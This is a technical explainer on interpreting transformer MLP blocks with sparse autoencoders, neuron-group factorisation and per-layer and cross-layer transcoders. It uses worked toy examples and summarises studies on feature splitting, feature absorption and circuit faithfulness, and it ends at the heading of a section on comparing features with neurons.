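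Neurons like this seem to be most common in early layers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers, each limited to a few neurons, to detect more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models. Many early neurons fired on large collections of unrelated word sequences, and a phrase such as "social security" could be identified only from several of them together. Some middle-layer neurons seemed to respond to only one property, such as text being Python code, although the method could not prove that they respond to nothing else.

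Superposition could explain the shared neurons, but training can also produce them without it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which very few neurons, sometimes only one, could be active at a time, and the neurons still responded to mixtures. Suppose a text has one of four equally likely properties, each property determines the next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one property, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two properties, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so sharing the neuron improves the predictions. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and looked for better units in its activations.

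### Encoder, decoder and loss

In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), each learned feature has an encoder direction e, which reads the activation vector h, and a decoder direction d, which helps rebuild it as ĥ:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, b and cᵢ are learned constants, and the number of features m is usually several times the length of h. These formulas have the same form as an ungated MLP block, with e as the reading vector and d as the value vector. Training adjusts all the directions and constants to minimise, on average over many activation vectors,

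|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most feature activations to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Training needs no labels, so researchers work out afterwards what each feature means from the texts that activate it and from its output.

A block's own neurons already form a dictionary that reconstructs the hidden activations exactly, if each neuron is split by sign and each resulting unit uses its own axis as both encoder and decoder direction. However, many of these units are active at once. An SAE gives up some reconstruction accuracy to describe each vector with fewer active units.

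### Three features in two neurons

Suppose two neurons have the activations (1, 0) on Korean text, (0, 1) on HTTP requests and (1, 1) on citations, and only one of the three occurs at a time. Both neurons are polysemantic. An SAE can still separate the three properties with the decoder directions (1, 0) for Korean, (0, 1) for HTTP and (0.71, 0.71) for citations, and these encoders:

- Korean: ReLU(a₁ − a₂)
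- HTTP: ReLU(a₂ − a₁)
- Citations: ReLU(1.41a₁ + 1.41a₂ − 1.41)

| Text | Neurons | Korean feature | HTTP feature | Citation feature | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| HTTP request | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Citation | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | (1, 1) |

The Korean feature has encoder direction (1, −1) but decoder direction (1, 0), because the encoder has to subtract the second neuron's activation to rule out citations.

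The Korean and HTTP features together could also rebuild (1, 1) exactly. The sum in the L1 penalty would then be 2, compared with 1.41 for the citation feature alone, so the penalty favours a separate feature for citations. It would favour the same dictionary if (1, 1) came from texts that contain both Korean and an HTTP request, so the activation vectors alone are not enough to tell whether (1, 1) represents citations or that combination.

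The encoder can also make mistakes when the dictionary is right. If a strongly Korean text gives the vector (2, 0), the Korean feature correctly activates at 2, but the citation feature also activates, at 1.41. A slower algorithm that searches for the best combination of features for each vector would avoid this. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because such a search might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

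### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty shrinks the activations of the features that remain active. If a feature's correct activation is 3 and its decoder direction has length one, the loss for a learned activation f is (3 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the learned activation is 2.5. Training could also lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by making the encoder weights smaller and the decoder weights larger. The same rescaling is possible between a neuron's up and down projections. Designers usually prevent this in sparse autoencoders by fixing the length of the decoder directions.

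Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the sparsity penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest values for each vector and sets the rest to zero, which leaves reconstruction error as the only main term in the loss. k fixes L0, the average number of features active per token. On GPT-2, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU at the same L0, and the gap grew with dictionary size.

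A fixed k gives every token the same number of active features, regardless of how much its vector contains. BatchTopK instead sets a total for a batch of tokens and lets the number per token vary. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a lower reconstruction error than TopK on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 32 active features in both designs.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θ. It outputs the encoder's value z unchanged if z is above θ, and zero otherwise. Suppose z is 3 when a property is present and 0.4 when it is absent. ReLU outputs the false 0.4. Lowering the feature's constant by 0.4 removes it but also reduces the 3 to 2.6. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 changes the 0.4 to 0 and leaves the 3 unchanged.

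In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations. For a single vector, a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves that number the same, so the penalty provides no gradient for ordinary gradient descent. The average number over many vectors does change, and they estimated its gradient from the vectors whose z lies close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same L0, and its features were about equally interpretable.

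Better reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a test on artificial data made from 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. In a real language model, nobody knows the true number of active features or whether such a number exists.

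### Hidden activations, block output or residual stream

The place where researchers fit an SAE determines what its features can reveal about the gate, up and down projections.

When h is the vector of hidden activations (a₁, …, aₙ), each decoder direction is a weighted group of neurons. Multiplying this direction by W_down gives exactly what the feature writes to the residual stream. In the two-neuron example, the citation feature writes 0.71 times the sum of the two value vectors. The gate and up projections have already acted. An analyst can look up the reading vectors of each neuron in the group, but the SAE does not summarise them into one condition. Hidden activations also depend on the arbitrary scale of each neuron's w_up, so multiplying w_up by 10 makes errors in that neuron's activation count 100 times as much in the SAE's loss.

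An SAE on the block's output avoids this problem because rescaling does not affect the output. Its decoder directions are combinations of value vectors, but a direction alone is not enough to identify the neurons that produced it. The block has more value vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so many combinations of neurons add up to the same output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the hidden activations have a privileged basis, while the output does not.

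A feature found in the residual stream need not come from any particular block, so such features are more useful for studying what a block reads. Apart from the rescaling in the normalisation step, the dot products of a feature's decoder direction with w_gate and w_up show how much the feature changes a neuron's g and u.

### The 2023 study of a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues fitted their SAEs to the hidden activations of a one-layer transformer with an ungated ReLU block of 512 neurons. They collected 8 billion activation vectors and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In a one-layer model, only a normalisation step and the unembedding matrix follow the block, so a feature's effect on next-token scores is almost linear and easy to calculate.

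Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of these responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. The feature's decoder direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons. No neuron has a similar role. Arabic script appears only once among the 20 strongest examples for every neuron in the block, and the neuron whose activity best matches the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The SAE's training used no information about the model's output, so this is good evidence that the model uses the direction.

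The Arabic feature was hand-picked, so Bricken and colleagues also compared features and neurons more broadly. One of the researchers scored the interpretability of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples covered the full range of activation strengths, because polysemantic neurons often look consistent at their strongest activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means the annotator could not guess what the neuron represented and anything above 8 counts as quite interpretable. In an automated test, the language model Claude wrote a description of each unit and then used it to judge whether the unit promotes a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, with 50% expected by chance.

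These differences are large, but they come from a small model with only 512 neurons to represent many kinds of internet text. Neurons may do better in the middle layers of larger models, where Gurnee and colleagues found some that seem to be dedicated to particular features. In a control experiment, a copy of the small model with shuffled weights yielded mostly features for single tokens.

When Bricken and colleagues replaced the hidden activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the block kept 79% of its benefit to the model's predictions. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. They warned that closing the remaining gap might take more and more features.

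### What larger dictionaries have shown

Gao and colleagues scaled the method up to GPT-4, training an SAE with 16 million features on its residual stream. They found that larger dictionaries did better on most tests, including one of whether some feature matches a known property, such as the language of a text.

The SAE's reconstruction still lost much of the original computation. When it replaced the real residual stream, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on the scale that Bricken and colleagues used, but the score is that high only because the scale compares the reconstruction with deleting the residual stream, which ruins the model.

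Adding features may never eliminate the reconstruction error. The formula that best fit the errors of SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations includes a term that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. With 128 active features, this term is about 18% of the variance. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activation vector may be unstructured noise or have a structure that sparse features cannot capture.

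Large dictionaries also waste capacity on features that never activate. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were in use. Gao and colleagues reduced the unused share to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing each encoder direction to match its decoder direction and by training inactive features on the remaining reconstruction error.

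Even a perfect reconstruction would not prove that the features are meaningful. As Gao and colleagues note, a dictionary with unlimited features could assign a separate feature to every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each vector without error using only one active feature per token, but it would explain nothing.

### Feature splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one broad feature often gives way to several narrower ones. This is called feature splitting. In the one-layer model, the dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 features had three.

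Of the three features, one fires mainly on letters and another on digits. The digit feature rarely predicts another digit, which makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into one token. The third puzzled Bricken and colleagues until they decoded its strongest examples and found ordinary text. Splitting thus revealed distinctions that matter to the model's predictions.

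It also means the number of features for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues suggest treating a small dictionary as a summary of a larger one. But the correspondence is loose, because features can merge as well as split between sizes, and dictionaries of the same size can differ when training starts from different random weights.

### Feature absorption

A more serious problem is that a feature that seems to represent a general property can fail to fire in some cases where the property is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from an SAE on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. One feature is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A feature specific to "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction has a component along the "starts with S" direction. That component is relatively small, but the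 feature fires about five times as strongly as the general feature would, so it contributes roughly as much along that direction.

Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of "short". Switching off the "short" feature affected the answer far more than switching off any other feature. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, switching that feature off had no significant effect, which showed that it had absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature.

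The two-neuron example shows why sparsity causes this. Let (1, 0) now stand for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for everything else about the word "short", so "short" is (1, 1). Two separate features would describe the word correctly, with a penalty of 2. A single combined feature reduces the penalty to 1.41, but it requires the "starts with S" feature to stay off, as the Korean feature did for citations.

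Chanin and colleagues confirmed this explanation with artificial data. An SAE recovered four independent features perfectly, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. TopK SAEs had it too, because merging two features into one also reduces the number they need to activate. The language-model tests covered only first letters, but language has many broad properties that always accompany narrower ones. An inactive feature therefore doesn't show that the property is absent.

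### Which features are present, but not how the block computed them

An SAE of this kind is trained only on a block's hidden activation vectors. Its training doesn't use the gate and up projections or the block's inputs, so pairing each input with the wrong activation vector would not change the features it learns.

Fitting one SAE to the block's input and another to its output does not solve the problem, because the effect of an input feature in a gated block depends on the other features in the input. For the neuron with w_gate = (1, 0) and w_up = (0, 1), an input feature that adds 1 to the second coordinate raises the activation by 2.86 when the input is (3, 2), but lowers it by 0.14 when the input is (−3, 2) and the gate is closed. Every one of the block's thousands of neurons has this dependence.

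Researchers can test how a feature affects the model's later computation by editing its activation. To change the activation from f to f′, they add (f′ − f)d to the original vector, where d is the feature's decoder direction. This leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If they replaced the whole vector with an edited reconstruction, the result would mix the effect of changing the feature with the effect of removing the error.

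Even a successful edit may not show how the model usually computes its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 counterexample in which Makelov and colleagues edited along a direction with two parts. One part tracked a concept but did not affect the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the model's answer through a route the model did not ordinarily use.

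### Features as groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, build a dictionary that stays closer to the neurons. They record the hidden activations on a set of texts in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ ZC

Each column of Z is a feature, which is a weighted group of neurons, and each column of C lists how much of each feature one token contains. The entries of C cannot be negative, so features can only be added together. The entries of Z can have either sign, which suits gated neurons because their activations can be negative. This method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation.

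The algorithm starts from random matrices and alternates between finding the best Z for the current C and improving C for the current Z. At each step, it keeps only the 1% of neurons with the largest weights in each feature, which is about 140 neurons in a Llama-3.1-8B block. Multiplying a feature by W_down gives the direction the feature writes. The method has no encoder, and C directly records which tokens produced each feature.

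Shafran and colleagues factorised activations from 200 sentences about 20 concepts into 100 to 400 features. A language model described each feature and wrote new sentences that did or did not fit the description. More than three quarters of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the non-fitting ones. On this test, the method did about as well as large public SAEs trained on block outputs, and better than SAEs with the same number of features trained on the same 200 sentences.

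The method's clearest advantage was in steering, which was tested by amplifying a feature while the model continued the phrase "I think that". A language model rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the feature's concept. The new features beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. They often matched or beat a supervised method that takes the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept. But steering remained unreliable, with average combined scores of 0.10 to 0.45 out of 2 in the five Llama layers.

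The comparison is also uneven. The small SAEs had very little data, which Shafran and colleagues report made training unstable. The public SAEs had to cover all kinds of text, and their features were sampled at random, while the factorisation worked on sentences written to illustrate clear concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the factorisation competes with SAEs in small tests but that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

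In GPT-2, the features for the seven days of the week share a core group of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. Amplifying the core group raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the scores of the other days in 40 of 42 cases. Each core neuron responds to seven different words, but it has a clear function as part of the group.

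Shafran and colleagues argue that feature splitting may reflect how the model combines neurons and need not be a by-product of SAE training. When they factorised the features again into fewer and fewer groups, features for specific days merged into "weekend" and then into "day of the week". In a broader test on Llama, 46% of the tokens that narrow features promoted most were also among the top 50 for the broader feature above them, compared with 5% for unrelated features. The method itself produces some of this overlap, because it constructs the broad features to approximate the narrow ones, so they share neurons.

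Because the experiments use at most a few hundred features for thousands of neurons, they cannot show whether a block represents more features than it has neurons. The factorisation also starts from the hidden activations, so it identifies which neurons fire together but does not explain how their gate and up projections cause this.

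## Transcoders: a sparse substitute for the whole block

A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that takes a block's input x and predicts the block's output y. A sparse autoencoder fitted to the output only has to describe y, whereas a transcoder has to work out y from what the block reads. Its formulas otherwise look familiar:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

ŷ = b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ

Training minimises the average of

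|y − ŷ|² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

The encoder direction e now reads the same vector as the gate and up projections, and the decoder direction d writes to the residual stream. Each feature therefore has a reading direction and a writing direction, as a neuron does. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) was the first rigorous evaluation of this design.

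### How ReLU features imitate a gated neuron

A gated neuron multiplies two linear projections of its input, while a standard transcoder feature uses only one. Two transcoder features can still approximate a gated neuron. For the example neuron with w_gate = (1, 0) and w_up = (0, 1), we can use two features that each have an encoder bias of −1. One has encoder (1, 1) and decoder 1.45 w_down, and the other has encoder (1, −1) and decoder −1.45 w_down.

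| Input x | Neuron's activation | Feature (1, 1) | Feature (1, −1) | Multiple of w_down from the two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 5.7 | 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| (3, −2) | −5.7 | 0 | 4 | −5.8 |
| (4, 1) | 3.9 | 4 | 2 | 2.9 |
| (−3, 2) | −0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, 10) | −1.4 | 6 | 0 | 8.7 |

The two encoders are the neuron's effective encoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that many features in trained transcoders are copies of neurons. The imitation fails on (−3, 10), where the neuron's gate is closed but the (1, 1) feature still fires. If such inputs are rare in the training text, the mistake barely affects the loss. More features could correct it but would reduce sparsity.

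### A fixed weight between two features

A feature in a later layer reads what earlier features wrote to the residual stream. Feature i adds fᵢdᵢ to the stream, and a later feature j takes the dot product of the stream with eⱼ. At the same token position, feature i therefore contributes

fᵢ × (dᵢ·eⱼ)

to the value that enters feature j's ReLU. The activation fᵢ depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on learned weights. If dᵢ = (1, 2) and eⱼ = (2, 1), the weight is 4 on every input, and feature i contributes 12 when its activation is 3 and 2 when its activation is 0.5. (The normalisation step also rescales the stream by an amount that varies with the input. Analysts usually hold that amount fixed at its value for the prompt they are studying.)

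Dunefsky and colleagues extend the formula to features at different token positions. An attention head applies a fixed matrix to what it reads from the source position and scales the result by how strongly it attends there, so the weight again splits into fixed and input-dependent parts. Their method takes the attention strengths as given. They also compare encoders with the model's input vectors for single tokens. For one GPT-2 feature, the best-matching tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects Eastern European surnames.

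Now let the later unit be a gated neuron. Feature i adds fᵢ(dᵢ·w_gate) to g and fᵢ(dᵢ·w_up) to u, and both dot products are fixed. But the neuron's activation is φ(g)u, and a small increase in fᵢ changes it at the rate

φ′(g)u(dᵢ·w_gate) + φ(g)(dᵢ·w_up)

Both g and u depend on everything else in the stream, so the same feature can raise the activation on one input and lower it on another. To get a single weight, an analyst has to linearise the neuron by fixing g and u at their values on one input, and that weight holds only near that input.

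An ungated neuron has one reading vector, so it has the same kind of fixed weight as a transcoder feature. Dunefsky and colleagues worked on ungated models, and their argument for transcoders is about SAE features rather than neurons. With SAEs on both sides of a block, features connect through all of the block's neurons. A transcoder feature replaces that whole path with one encoder vector and one decoder vector.

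Fixed weights can mislead, because millions of features share the stream and almost any two overlap somewhat by chance. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call this interference. They plotted the strongest weights of a feature that promotes names of games, and many led to features with no clear connection to games. Some pairs with a large weight never fire on the same text, so their connection never matters. To remove such pairs, the researchers multiplied the weight by the average of fᵢfⱼ divided by the average of fⱼ. Many more of the games feature's top connections then made sense. But the corrected weight depends on data again, and it handles inhibition poorly. If feature i keeps feature j from firing, the two rarely fire together, so the correction shrinks a connection that matters.

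### First comparisons with sparse autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced one block's output with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. At equal sparsity, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on block outputs, and their lead seemed to grow with model size. But the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, so better-tuned SAEs might have matched them.

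They also judged 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. The SAE was trained on the block's input here, so that both encoders received the same vector. They found a clear pattern in about the same number of each, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. However, 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder features.

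In a case study, they tried to work out what a GPT-2 feature detects without reading any text that activates it. They picked feature 355 in the layer-8 transcoder and traced its inputs on one example, using only activations and weights. At the feature's own position, the main contributions came from features for semicolons. Earlier positions contributed an opening bracket, a surname and years such as 1973. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside citations, then looked at the examples that activated it most strongly, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is a stricter test than reading the examples first and then finding a circuit that fits them, but they chose this case to describe in detail from a handful of similar attempts.

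Dunefsky and colleagues also used prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should exceed 37. They studied the block in GPT-2's layer 10, which an earlier analysis had found important for this task, and kept only the transcoder features or neurons whose activations varied most over 100 such prompts. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved the behaviour better than neurons. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original block.

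### Skip transcoders

If 32 transcoder features are active, small changes in x can move the output along at most 32 directions. A dense block usually responds along many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, address this mismatch by adding a learned matrix S that maps the input straight to the output:

ŷ = b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ + Sx

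They call this a skip transcoder. S can model the roughly linear part of the block's behaviour, leaving the features to model the rest.

They compared it with SAEs trained on block outputs, using TopK encoders for both. A language model described each feature from examples, then used only the description to judge whether new examples fit. The table gives its accuracy on one such test, judging whether highlighted tokens activate the feature, and the percentage increase in the interpreted model's loss when the dictionary's output replaces the block's. Values are in the order SAE / plain transcoder / skip transcoder.

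| Model | Active features | Accuracy of descriptions (%) | Increase in loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

Skip transcoders did better on both measures in every model. Plain transcoders had clearer features than SAEs but damaged predictions more, which conflicts with the results of Dunefsky and colleagues. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) also says plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs, and uses the skip connection for that reason. In the table, the plain transcoder's loss rose when it was allowed 64 active features instead of 32. The extra features should have made it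 more accurate, so something may have gone wrong in training.

Paulo and colleagues found, however, that SAEs and skip transcoders did about equally well when a classifier used their features to detect properties of text, and that transcoders had about as much feature absorption as SAEs.

The skip connection also moves part of the block's computation outside the features. In a model as wide as Gemma 3 4B, S would have about 6.6 million weights, and Paulo and colleagues left interpreting it for later. Connections between features remain fixed, but feature i's output can now also reach feature j through the S of an intermediate layer, which adds the constant term eⱼ·(S dᵢ) to the weight between them.

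### A test with known value vectors

All these comparisons measure reconstruction or how readable the features are, because nobody knows the true features of an ordinary model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a model whose correct decomposition is known. It has five layers, a residual stream of width 256 and ungated ReLU blocks of 8,192 neurons, and it was trained on simple children's stories. At each token, only the eight most active neurons in a block keep their activations. The block's output is therefore a sum of eight known value vectors, which is the kind of decomposition that sparse dictionaries are meant to recover.

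They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the output of the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For every true value vector, they found the closest decoder direction and recorded the cosine between the two.

| Measure | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average cosine with the true value vectors | 0.465 | 0.709 |

The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and its match with the true vectors was 52.6% higher. It also recovered the neurons' reading vectors, with an average cosine of 0.564. The ranking stayed the same with 4 or 16 active features, with BatchTopK, and with another SAE variant that nests small dictionaries inside larger ones.

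The SAE could in principle have used the true value vectors as its decoder directions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that it instead learned directions that are convenient for reconstructing the output but do not match the mechanism. The encoder may also have contributed, because the 8,192 value vectors overlap heavily in 256 dimensions, and a single dot product per feature may not be enough to tell from the output which eight neurons fired. The transcoder avoided this problem because it could have reproduced the block exactly by copying its weights.

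It did not do so, even under these favourable conditions. At a cosine of 0.709, only about half of a learned vector's squared length lies along the true direction. If all the directions were random, the closest match would have a cosine of about 0.23.

The result supports transcoders over SAEs for sparse, ungated blocks. It may not extend to ordinary blocks, where many neurons are active at once and so there may be no short list of true vectors to recover, or to gated blocks, which a ReLU transcoder cannot copy even in principle. The model is also tiny, and its neurons are unusually easy to interpret. A language model's descriptions of them were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicts text equally well.

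To get closer to ordinary blocks, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. For example, one dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", the word "again" and expressions of time. Training a transcoder on this dense copy would be a much more realistic test, with the sparse neurons still available as a reference, but the comparison with SAEs used only the sparse block.

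### Matching the output by another route

Because a transcoder stands in for a computation, it can fail in a way that an SAE cannot, by producing the right outputs through a different mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, gives a small example. The original network computes the absolute value of every input coordinate, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns the same neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that fires only on this input and writes the answer directly.

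The original network processes that input like any other. Memorising it makes the transcoder sparser, because one active feature replaces three. Real training text contains many repeated passages, such as licences and boilerplate, but Olah did not test a language model.

Olah's possible remedy is to penalise the transcoder for responding differently from the original block to small changes in the input. In the toy network, this removed the memorising feature. Without such a penalty, the responses can differ noticeably. When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared them in Gemma 3, transcoders in late layers matched the block less well than its own most active neurons did.

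### Features that write to several layers

Models often strengthen the same feature over many layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer has to learn that feature again. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this repetition. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for that layer's block and every later one. The predicted output of the block in layer ℓ is the sum of the contributions from all features in layers 1 to ℓ. All layers train together, and the loss adds up their reconstruction errors.

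For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features with per-layer transcoders. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in layer 1. In an example graph for a capital-city analogy, paths from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 steps between features with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

Their largest dictionary for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. They replaced all the model's MLP blocks with it at once and tested it on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The substitute predicted the same token half the time, more often than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, the reconstruction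 error was 21.7% even with 235 active features per token.

The additional decoders take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100. With the same training compute, they found the cross-layer design better than the per-layer design on some measures and about equal on others. The benefit may depend on the model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two designs preserved an image model's accuracy about equally well. Researchers still use per-layer transcoders for language models. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used them to study planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

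### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Ameisen and colleagues noticed that a shorter path can misrepresent the model's computation. In the Copenhagen example, per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer version omitted this reinforcement. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the training objective encourages such omissions.

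They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of its two inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer work out the two XORs:

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

One neuron in the second layer adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it fires only if both XORs are true. Per-layer transcoders recovered these two steps. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder's circuit implies that the second layer does not need the first layer's results, but cutting the connection between the layers breaks the real network.

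The sparsity penalty for this shortcut is small. Ameisen and colleagues penalize each active feature according to the length of all its decoder directions joined into one vector. Four decoder directions of length one give a joined vector of length √4 = 2, while four separate features with one such direction each would have a total length of 4. A TopK encoder counts only active features, so additional decoders don't affect the count. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers as well usually adds less to the penalty or count than activating new features there.

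Real models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the top prediction came from its first two layers, whereas per-layer transcoders contributed at all depths.

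Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can also support different explanations of the same prediction. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and steering against them changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation. Lange and colleagues concede that they do not know the model's true mechanism, so the per-layer circuit could be the wrong one.

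Readers of an online version of the argument raised two objections. The first was that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the toy experiment could have tested with values other than 1 and −1. Lange agreed that the test was worth running but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two different procedures can multiply numbers equally well. The second was that the licence example might show only that one dictionary missed a feature. Lange answered that the objective rewards such misses and that more case studies were under way.

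Lange and colleagues considered the most promising fix to be penalizing each decoder direction separately, so that four directions of length one give a total penalty of 4. Hansen tried this on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers, so the way the penalty adds up decoder lengths may not be the main cause of the imbalance.

Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the residual stream in the original 18-layer model and in its substitute, then compared the effects in later layers. This bears on the dispute because a substitute that skips a step should match the original poorly, since a change made between two steps affects only the original. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and agreement declined with depth. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar scores, so the cross-layer design was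 not clearly less faithful on this measure. But the scores average over many features and prompts, so a missing step in one circuit would hardly affect them.

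## Are learned features easier to interpret than neurons?

In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found learned features far easier to interpret than neurons. Researchers have since repeated the comparison in models with billions of parameters, mostly with automatic tests. Their results conflict, partly because the tests measure different things.

### How the tests work

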